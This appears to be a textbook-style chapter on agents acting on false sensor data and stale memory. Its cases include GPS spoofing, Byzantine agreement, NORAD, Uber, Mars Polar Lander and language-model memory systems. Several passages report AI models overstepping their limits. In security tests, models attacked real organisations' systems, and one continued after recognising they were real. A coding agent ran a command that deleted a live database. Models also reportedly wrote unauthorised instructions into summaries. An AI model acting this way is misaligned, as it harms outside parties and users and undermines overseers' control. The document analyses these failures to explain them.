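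Two possible starting states differ on a sensor if its uncorrupted readings would differ between them at some point during the observation period. The agent can always recover the true state if and only if every pair of possible starting states differs on more than 2q sensors.

To see why, suppose only four sensors can distinguish state A from state B, and the attacker controls two sensors. In state A, the attacker can make two of the four report what they would report in B. In state B, the attacker can make the other two report what they would report in A. The agent receives the same data in both cases, with two sensors supporting each state, so it cannot tell which pair the attacker controls. Waiting for more readings does not help, because the attacker can continue indefinitely. At most p sensors can distinguish any pair of states, so q must always be less than half of p.

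Half is only an upper limit, and some systems can tolerate far fewer false sensors. A vehicle with two altimeters and three fuel gauges has five sensors, but the fuel gauges don't measure altitude, so a single false altimeter makes the altitude impossible to determine. Movement can help. Three position sensors on a train can't measure its speed at a single instant, but two readings from each can show it, so two accurate sensors are enough to correct for a false one when estimating speed as well as position.

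Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems of the type they study reach the ceiling. "Almost all" means that numbers drawn at random for a system's equations would have zero probability of producing an exception. But engineers do not design systems at random. A fuel gauge unaffected by altitude, for example, puts an exact zero into the equations, so exceptions are probably much more common in real machines than the theorem might suggest.

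Finding the false sensors is a separate difficulty. The best method finds the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain all the data, but doing so is NP-hard. Fawzi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, which chooses the state that minimises the total disagreement with the sensors. For the five altimeters, that state is the median reading. In some systems, the faster method can tolerate fewer attacked sensors than the NP-hard one.

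### Satellite-navigation spoofing

In satellite navigation, one attacker can control every source at once. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming only drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position and can report the loss. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellites with false timings, and the receiver calculates a false position, which it reports as valid.

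Many satellite navigation receivers compare the signals from different satellites. If five signals fit one position and a sixth does not, the receiver can ignore the sixth. But this check fails if a spoofer imitates all six consistently, because signals that appear to come from six satellites then all come from the spoofer.

An outlier test helps against a crude attack. Suppose a ship's navigation filter predicts its position from its speed and heading with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the receiver's errors have a standard deviation of 4 m. The gap between prediction and reading has a standard deviation of 5 m, so a three-sigma test discards any reading more than 15 m from the prediction. If a spoofer suddenly shifts the ship's apparent position by 500 m, the filter rejects the false reading.

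A patient spoofer can instead shift the apparent position by 1 m each second. The filter's gain is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so with each reading it closes 36% of the gap. Leaving aside random noise, the gap grows until each correction equals the shift:

gap = 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 m

This is far below the 15 m limit. After ten minutes, the filter's estimate is about 600 m from the ship's true position, and every reading has passed the test. A spoofer who knows the filter's settings could move the false position faster, up to about 5 m per second, before the test began to reject readings.

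To catch this, the ship needs a source that the spoofer does not control, such as a radar bearing on a lighthouse or a depth reading to compare with the chart. Onboard motion sensors also help against fast shifts, but they are less useful against slow ones because their own errors build up over time and can look much the same.

### Agreement when some parties lie

So far, a single receiver has collected all the reports. If several agents have to act together, a liar can also tell each of them something different. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order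 he sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant tells the first that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant has to attack, so he also has to attack if the commander gave different orders.

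The same argument applies to the second lieutenant, who has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. If a traitorous commander deliberately creates perceptual aliasing by ordering one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, both will therefore obey.

Larger groups face the same limit. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of m generals, and one traitor among the three would spoil only m parts. That would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. Coping with m traitors therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not help.

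If one of four generals is a traitor, the other three can still agree on what to do. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received from the commander, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. The number of messages rises steeply with the number of traitors. Seven generals, two of them traitors, need more than a hundred messages for one order.

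The limit is a third here, compared with a half for sensors, because a traitor can send different messages to different people, while a false sensor reports to one place. Unforgeable signatures remove this advantage. The lieutenants can show each other the signed orders they received, and two conflicting orders signed by the commander prove that he is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that with such signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

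A signature proves who sent a message, but the message can still be false. Lamport and colleagues discuss a missile-defence system in which several computers use data from a radar. If the radar is faulty, their method ensures that all the working computers use the same value, which may be meaningless. They therefore call for redundant radars as well as redundant computers.

### An exercise mistaken for an attack

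Redundant sensors proved useful on 9 November 1979, when a false attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alert procedures for a mass attack.

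NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several screens in different countries therefore showed the same attack, but the information all came from one source. Some commanders also received data directly from the warning satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches or missiles. Officers at other command centres spotted contradictions within a minute, and a conference of senior officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, air-defence aircraft and the president's airborne command post had taken off. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

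Officers could not tell from the display alone whether an attack was real, because a good test scenario looks just like an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack that day was one in a million and the chance of test data reaching the live display was one in 10,000. After the alarm, the probability of a real attack would be about 1%. If working radars would miss such an attack only one time in 1,000 and they detected nothing, the probability would fall to about one in 100,000. An officer who had never considered that test data could reach the display would have found the alarm far more convincing.

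How the test data got there is uncertain, though popular accounts often blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The US government's audit office (GAO) agreed that test data had entered the live system by accident. According to its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the military then spent $16 million on a separate site so that nobody would need to run tests on the live computers.

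A related fault caused two more false alarms in June 1980. NORAD tested its communication lines by sending warning messages in which the number of attacking missiles was normally zero. A faulty component began inserting other numbers. NORAD then changed the line tests to a format that no one could confuse with a warning.

Brown told Carter that the 1979 incident was reassuring overall because the system had corrected its own error, but GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The quick correction supports Brown's view in one respect, since it shows the value of getting sensor data by routes that bypassed the faulty display. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened during a real crisis, when officers would have thought an attack much more likely even before the alarm.

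### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the opposite mistake. Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations while taking security tests. In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

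The false statement, though not a lie, came from the source the models had most reason to trust, and it changed how they interpreted everything that followed. Designers fill such simulations with realistic details, so a model should expect to see something like a realistic company website whether the company is real or invented. As Anthropic points out, realism alone would not have shown that a target was outside the test.

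The model Claude Mythos 5 did consider that it might be on the real internet. It planned to publish a harmful software package in a public code library, and early in the run it reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof. Both were poor evidence, since the organisations were genuine and a real computer in 2026 also shows a date in 2026. When 15 real systems ran the package, the model assumed the activity it saw was part of the staged environment.

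Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely on the real internet. The odds that it is in a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the probability that the systems are real rises to about 17%. A simulation is still more likely, but a 17% chance of attacking strangers is a strong reason to stop and ask. Mythos 5 seems to have settled on the more likely explanation and acted as if it were certain.

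In another incident, an unreleased research model also assumed that the machines it reached were simulated. It later noticed that one belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the test, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The account was useful evidence because the test's designers had no obvious reason to invent an unrelated one.

The behaviour of the third model, Claude Opus 4.7, is harder to explain by a false belief. In its scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that it had reached a real company's systems but continued. Anthropic reports that in two of these runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic gives this reason for every run where a model knew the system was real and continued, so it is unclear why the model continued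 in the other two.

The evidence for what the models believed is reasoning they wrote during the runs, unlike the explanation Crane's agent gave afterwards, but Anthropic selected the excerpts. Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That conclusion suits a company selling those models, although Anthropic also criticises the lengths to which Mythos 5 went and reports discussing an outside review with the evaluation organisation METR. The classification fits the research model best, since that model stopped once it knew the truth. It fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model's correct belief about the target did not change what it did.

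Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems they could attack. A model that kept to such a list would not have attacked the three organisations, even if it wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

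## Memory of things out of view

Even accurate sensors and honest sources cover only a small part of the world at a time, so an agent has to rely on what it observed earlier for everything out of view.

### The persistence assumption

To act on a stored observation, an agent has to assume that what it saw has not changed since. An office robot that saw a parcel in the mail room ten minutes ago goes back there to fetch it because parcels usually stay where people leave them. An agent that made no such assumptions would have to look at everything again before each action, and the first thing it checked would be out of view by the time it reached the last.

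People assume, without noticing, that things stay as they were unless something changes them. AI researchers found out how much this assumption covers when they tried to write it down in logic, and John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the difficulty the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a program has a rule that pushing a door opens it. The program cannot conclude from this rule that a parcel is still on the table or that the lights are still on after the push. If it needed a separate rule for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, a robot with 50 actions and 1,000 facts would need close to 50,000 rules. The usual solution is one general rule that every fact persists unless the program has information about an event that changes it.

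That rule works well for changes the robot makes itself. It is much less safe when people change things while the robot is elsewhere, because the program has no record of the change and so keeps the old fact. In a POMDP, the transition model can give each fact some probability of changing at every step, whether or not the agent observes a change.

### How quickly a memory should lose its value

Suppose a robot sees an open door and drives away. People open and close the door at random, so that it switches either way at a rate of 0.1 a minute. Let p be the probability that the door is open t minutes later. It rises when a closed door opens and falls when an open door closes:

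dp/dt = 0.1(1 − p) − 0.1p

The robot saw the door open, so p starts at 1, and the solution is

p(t) = 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.2t)

| Minutes since the robot saw the door open | Correct probability that it is open | Belief of a robot that stores "open" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1 |

After ten minutes the memory is only slightly better than a coin toss, and after thirty it is worthless.

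How long the memory is useful depends on the decision. If the route through the door saves the robot 4 minutes when the door is open and loses it 6 when it has to turn back, the expected saving is 10p − 6 minutes, where p is the probability that the door is open. The route is worth taking only while p is above 0.6, or for about eight minutes after the observation. A robot that stores "open" takes the route whenever it is shorter on the map. Half an hour after the observation, it still expects to save 4 minutes but loses one on average.

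Memories do not always fade towards 0.5. If the door opens at rate a and closes at rate b, it is open for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time in the long run, and the probability falls towards that figure:

p(t) = a/(a + b) + (b/(a + b)) · e^(−(a + b)t)

A door that people usually shut behind them might have an opening rate a of 0.02 per minute and a closing rate b of 0.18 per minute. Four minutes after the robot sees that the door is open, it is about as likely to be closed as open, and after ten minutes the probability that it is open is 0.22. By then the robot should plan for a closed door, even though it last saw the door open.

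The robot may not know the rates either. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that this is an ordinary door, switching at 0.1 a minute, or that someone has wedged it open, so it switches at only 0.001 a minute. An hour later, the correct probability that the door is open is 0.72, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary door. If the robot returns and finds it still open, the probability that it is wedged rises from 0.5 to 0.65. By looking again, the robot also learns how long to trust its memory next time.

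A plan that relies on several memories becomes unreliable sooner than any one of them. Suppose a robot has just seen that all five doors on its route are open, and each door switches between open and closed at a rate of 0.1 per minute. The chance that all five are open is 0.62 after one minute and 0.15 after five minutes.

The robot can do these calculations only if it stores the time of each observation. An entry that reads only "door open" looks the same after ten seconds and after ten days. An expiry date on each entry is a rough substitute for the full calculation.

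A moving object's speed and direction often stay steady for a few seconds, so an agent that loses sight of a cyclist behind a van can predict where the cyclist will come out. To do this, it needs a series of past positions, because it can't calculate speed from a single position.

### Losing what was known

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 m away, but it kept discarding the evidence of which way she was moving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

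According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the goal assigned to its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to move along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, as if the object had just appeared.

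| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
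| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later, she was too far into the lane to avoid by steering, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then held back its planned braking for a full second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began planning to slow down, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

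A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers about 6 m between the first detection and the moment the software recognised the emergency. Over a few seconds, her positions would have shown steady movement towards the car's lane. There was time to respond to this movement. With braking limited to 7 m/s² and building up at 5 m/s³, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. At that speed, it covers 42 m in just over two seconds.

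Reclassifying an object gives no reason to doubt its past positions. The software kept only one estimate of the woman's class, and when that estimate changed, it discarded everything attached to it, including her past positions. If it had divided probability among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", it could have shifted probability from one class to another and kept the positions.

The lost history explains only part of the error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same classification long enough to use some history, but it still predicted that the pedestrian would move along the left lane. It had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of movement to work from, less than half a metre of walking, so the goal it had assigned her probably determined the prediction. That goal was wrong because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

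Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber reported that in its own simulation of the crash, a new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

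NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The report also blames Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

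### Keeping a record too long

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, probably because the lander's software kept a signal it should have thrown away. The fullest account is *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software was to shut off the descent engines as soon as one leg touched down, because a lander with its engines running could tip over. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 m, while the lander hung from its parachute, and the jolt tended to set off a false signal lasting a few hundredths of a second or less.

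The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. This filtered out signals shorter than 10 milliseconds, but a signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two readings. A signal of 16 milliseconds would do so about 60% of the time, depending on when it began. When engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in Mars-like conditions, the longest false signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds. A signal that long from a single leg was enough for the software to count a touchdown.

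The software then stored "touched down" for that leg, and nothing in the program could change the entry back, even though the sensor correctly showed no contact in some 6,000 readings over the next minute.

At 40 m the radar enabled the engine shut-off. The software first tested each sensor by checking whether it was already signalling contact, which would have been too early. The sensor was not, so it passed. But the software used the stored entry to decide whether to stop the engines, and that entry, which it had not tested, still recorded a touchdown. Casani, who chaired the review board, told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) that the lander was probably descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped and hit the ground at about 22, against a planned 2.4.

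Keeping the entry would have made sense after a real touchdown, because a lander does not take off again. But a brief signal at 1,500 m is very poor evidence of landing, and the radar reading that enabled the shut-off showed that the lander was still 40 m above the ground. The entry had never been true, so strictly speaking it was not a stale record. The software turned a momentary sensor error into a lasting false record, much as Schiaparelli's did when it added a second of bad turning rates to its attitude estimate.

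One line of code that reset the entry before each pair of readings would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the software for the 2001 lander. They had missed the need for it earlier for several reasons. A system requirement barred the use of touchdown data until just before landing, but nobody copied it into the software requirements, so no test covered it. Another requirement had the software start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload steady. In a 1998 test, the team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly, so the false signals did not appear. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

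Another test may have falsely reassured the team, because it simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, which the software correctly ignored. A sensor that came on briefly and recovered was more dangerous, because by the time the software tested the sensor, only the stored entry was wrong. The fault came to light after the loss, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too soon, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut off later.

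Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so the evidence is indirect. The review board had little doubt about the cause but could not rule out others. NASA's independent review team concluded that if the lander reached the powered part of its descent, the engines almost certainly shut off too early (SpaceNews, *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). The code and the leg tests support that claim well, but no data show that the lander got that far.

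### A record out of step with the world

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes databases, servers and networks at a cloud provider. Terraform keeps a file listing the resources it manages. If a resource is missing from the file, Terraform plans to create it. Its "destroy" command deletes everything the file lists.

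Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the record on the old one. Without the record, Terraform treated the existing systems as absent, another case of the closed-world assumption, and began to build them all again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He stopped the build, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

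Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it began deleting them with the cloud provider's tools. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop as an archive and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev did not notice that the old record had replaced the new one. When the agent had trouble with the remaining deletions, it proposed the destroy command, arguing that Terraform should remove what Terraform had made. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

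| Moment | What existed | What the record listed |
|---|---|---|
| On the old laptop | Live systems | Live systems |
| On the new laptop | Live systems | Nothing |
| After the interrupted build | Live systems and duplicates | Duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Live systems and any remaining duplicates | Live systems |

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' work. The cloud provider had kept a hidden copy and restored it a day later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows of answers.

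Fortune (2026) identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing record did not itself cause the deletion. If the record had still listed only the duplicates, the same command would have removed only them. The command became dangerous when the agent restored an accurate record of the live systems.

By then Grigorev's memory of the record itself was out of date. He thought it listed the duplicates, which had been true until the agent unpacked the archive. The agent's mistake is harder to explain, because it had unpacked the archive itself and that step was probably still in its context. It may have lost track of having done this or failed to work out how unpacking the archive affected the destroy command, and Grigorev's account does not show which. Experiments that plant outdated entries in an agent's memory are a better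 way to tell these explanations apart than a single accident.

The first mismatch produced a list about twenty times longer than expected, and Grigorev acted on that warning. Nothing similar stopped the second, because the command ran with automatic approval and Terraform did not wait for anyone to confirm the deletions. Grigorev takes the blame. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live record into that folder and then run the command. He had also ignored the agent's advice to keep the new project separate. He has since moved the record to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop, and he now runs Terraform commands himself.

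### Memory altered after storage

Grigorev's record changed because the agent replaced a file. Human memory can change, or seem to, when a person later hears a false detail. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students a series of slides in which a red car turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw the car waiting at a stop sign and half at a yield sign, which tells drivers to give way. The students then answered twenty questions. One asked whether another car had passed the red one while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in another version, at the yield sign. About half the students got the version that named the wrong sign.

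After twenty minutes on an unrelated task, the students saw two slides side by side and chose the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so forgetting alone cannot explain the lower figure, and the misleading question must have drawn some students towards the wrong answer.

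Participants who chose the wrong sign might have remembered the right one but given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. To test this, Loftus and colleagues ran the experiment with 90 more people, then told them the questions might have been misleading. Of the 17 who had been misled and chosen wrongly, only 12% now identified both the sign they had seen and the one in the question.

In a third experiment, with 648 students, the misleading question lowered accuracy more when it came just before the test (31.5% correct) than when it came just after the slides (46%), averaged over delays from twenty minutes to a week. An old memory is weaker, so a fresh suggestion competes with it more easily. Students who received the misleading question just before the test were also more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

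It is less clear that the original memory changed. Suppose that 16% of the students in the first experiment remembered the sign. Of the rest, suppose that 40% took the sign from the question and the others guessed. Those who remembered would all choose correctly, and in total about 75% of students would choose correctly after a truthful question and 41% after a misleading one. These percentages match the observed results, even though the question would have changed nobody's memory and only supplied a sign to some students who didn't remember one.

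Another experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. When people had to fill in a diagram of the scene soon after the slides, 45% drew or named the right sign, which suggests that well over 16% had stored it at first. Some may have forgotten it during the twenty-minute task, but others probably still had the memory and chose the suggested sign anyway. Loftus and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show whether the new information alters the old memory or is stored alongside it and recalled instead. In later experiments that did not offer the suggested item as an option in the final test, misled people were as accurate as everyone else but slower to answer. This suggests that the old memory often survives and that the suggestion interferes with it.

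The effect is well established. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the third experiment online, using a crash video made in a computer game and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Loftus was one of the researchers, so the replication was not fully independent. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records it as a success. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a review of experiments from 1975 to 2025, also finds the effect reliable, though its size varies widely between conditions. The review attributes the effect partly to memory and partly to how people approach different kinds of test, and finds that warning people after they receive the false information reduces the effect.

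Giving the question some weight is not irrational. Suppose a witness has a faint memory of a stop sign that is right 60% of the time, and a questioner who is right 80% of the time mentions a yield sign. If the two are independent and both signs were equally likely beforehand, the yield sign now has a probability of

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

and the witness does well to doubt the memory. The trouble begins if the witness stores "yield sign" as something seen and loses the fact that it came from a question. An investigator may then take the testimony as independent support for the questioner's version, and count one person's mistake as two people's evidence.

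## Stale and lost memory in language-model agents

Language-model agents often remember a fact but lose its source. They can also lose its date or any doubt originally attached to it. The model's parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent has to save what it learns as text that the model rereads later.

### Where the agent keeps its memory

At each step, the model reads a text called its context, which holds its instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the tools, and the agent's earlier actions with their results. Anything stored elsewhere affects the next action only if the agent's software copies it into the context or the agent runs it as a program.

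| Form of memory | What it contains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The current task so far | The model follows an old fact although a newer one is also there |
| Compaction summary | A shorter version of an earlier context | The summary omits a detail or turns a guess into a statement |
| Notes | Text the agent writes for later sessions, often in a memory file | A note was true when the agent wrote it, but the world has changed |
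| Retrieved records | Stored entries that a search program picks out for the current task | The search misses the entry the agent needs or returns an outdated one |
| Skills | Scripts the agent saves and runs again | A script uses a tool in a way that no longer works |

Compaction is necessary because a context has a maximum length. During a long task the model summarises the older part and carries on from the summary, so it has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Losses also add up. If each compaction preserves a given detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives ten of them with probability

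0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The agent has no easy way to notice such a loss. If the summary omits a user's request to leave a certain folder alone, the new context looks just like one in which the user never made the request, which is another case of perceptual aliasing. A summary can also contain things nobody asked for. OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026 that models had written unauthorised instructions into their summaries.

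### What memory systems leave out

Many agents use a separate memory system that extracts facts from conversations, stores them and retrieves them later. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested six such systems on 56 short episodes. In each episode, the system stored a fact and then received conflicting information, such as a genuine correction or an unreliable rumour. The same model, Gemini-3-Flash, then answered questions from what each system had stored and, for comparison, from the full text.

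| What the model answered from | Earlier values correct | Source correct | Order of changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 66% | 77% |
| A-MEM | 100% | 65% | 68% |
| Cognee | 96% | 65% | 73% |
| MemoryOS | 89% | 34% | 55% |
| Graphiti | 96% | 42% | 45% |
| LangMem | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Mem0 | 71% | 18% | 36% |

The "source" column covers questions about where a piece of information came from and whether it had been disputed. The model got a third of these wrong even with the full text, so memory was not the only problem. Ding and Wu checked the wrong answers about sources by hand to separate the causes. With each system, the model misread a retrieved source six to nine times. The number of times the source was missing from the retrieved memory varied much more, from one for Cognee and two for A-MEM to 20 for Mem0, and tended to be higher for systems that compressed what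 they stored more heavily.

If a memory entry has no source attached, an agent cannot tell whether it is a correction or a rumour. The agent also cannot tell whether two matching entries came from two people or from one person twice, so it may count one person's report as two.

Two memory systems with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. LangMem answered 65% of questions correctly overall and Graphiti 62.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But LangMem was better at giving the current value of a fact (80% against 66%), while Graphiti was much better at giving the previous one (96% against 68%). LangMem would suit an agent that needs a customer's current address, and Graphiti one that needs the previous address to trace a parcel sent last year.

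Retrieval can also fail when the memory is complete. In some episodes, one session announced a change and another gave the new value. An ordinary search for relevant sessions led to the correct current value 8% of the time, compared with 92% when Ding and Wu supplied the relevant sessions themselves. The search often found one of the two sessions and missed the other.

These tests are small, and the systems tested store memories outside the context, so the results are only indirect evidence about compaction. But a compaction summary also compresses information, and it probably loses sources in the same way.

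### A guess stored as a certainty

An agent can form a false memory by drawing a hasty conclusion from an accurate observation. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service repeatedly time out. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. The service may only have been busy, but the agent will not find out, because it no longer makes the calls that could contradict its note. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

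An example shows how much the note overstates. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the service has shut down for good and a 90% probability that it is just busy at times, in which case half of all calls go unanswered. After three unanswered calls, the probability that it has shut down is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.47

If the agent made all three calls within a few seconds, a single busy spell could explain all the failures, and the probability is only about 0.18. The note "API X failed" in effect sets the probability to 1 in either case. Trying again an hour later would take almost no effort, and a single response from the API would settle the question.

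Liao and colleagues' remedy, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with a score for how well the evidence supports it. When a new observation supports a conclusion, its score p becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99, where Δ is the strength of the new evidence as judged by a language model. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the score drops to 0.25. The agent sees the alternatives and their scores whenever it retrieves the memory.

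The scores are not probabilities in the usual sense, and the paper acknowledges that they are not calibrated. A new conclusion always starts between 0.7 and 0.9, so "shut down" and "busy" can both start at 0.7 or more, although only one can be true. The formula also treats every observation as independent. If the model rates each unanswered call at 0.7, three calls raise "shut down" to 0.97, even if one busy spell caused all three. A contradiction always lowers the score to 0.25, regardless of whether two or fifty observations support the conclusion.

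Even so, rough scores may be better than none. In the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, an agent with BeliefMem succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 54% with the best rival memory system and 22% with no memory. When Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions. Replacing the scored alternatives with single conclusions cut success from 60% to 29%. That drop probably overstates the scores' contribution, since several rival systems also store single conclusions and did better than 29%.

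The 60% came from using only half of the stored experience. When the agent used all of it, its performance rose from 59% to 64% in homes like those it had experience of, but fell from 61% to 54% in unfamiliar ones. Liao and colleagues think the extra memories made the agent too specialized for the homes it knew.

### Outdated facts beside current ones

When Alexey Grigorev's coding agent proposed the command that deleted his live systems, the record of its earlier step was probably still in its context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses a newer fact when the old one is also in its context. It uses a benchmark with a list of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names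 Thomas Kyd. The correct answer in the test is Kyd, even though Beaumarchais wrote the play.

For each of 100 questions, a search program selected relevant statements for the model Qwen2.5-7B to answer from. These always included the current statement, which contained the answer. Increasing the number of statements from about four to about 34 reduced the model's accuracy from 45% to 32%.

Poikarayil and colleagues then took the 74 questions that had both a current and an outdated answer. For each question, they gave the model the current statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one.

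| Model | Correct without the outdated statement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

The instructions told both models that higher numbers were newer. In all 50 cases where adding the outdated statement made an answer wrong, the model gave the outdated value. Qwen3-14B was much less affected by the outdated statements, but it is both larger and newer than Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison does not show which of these helped. Both are also small models by the standards of late 2026.

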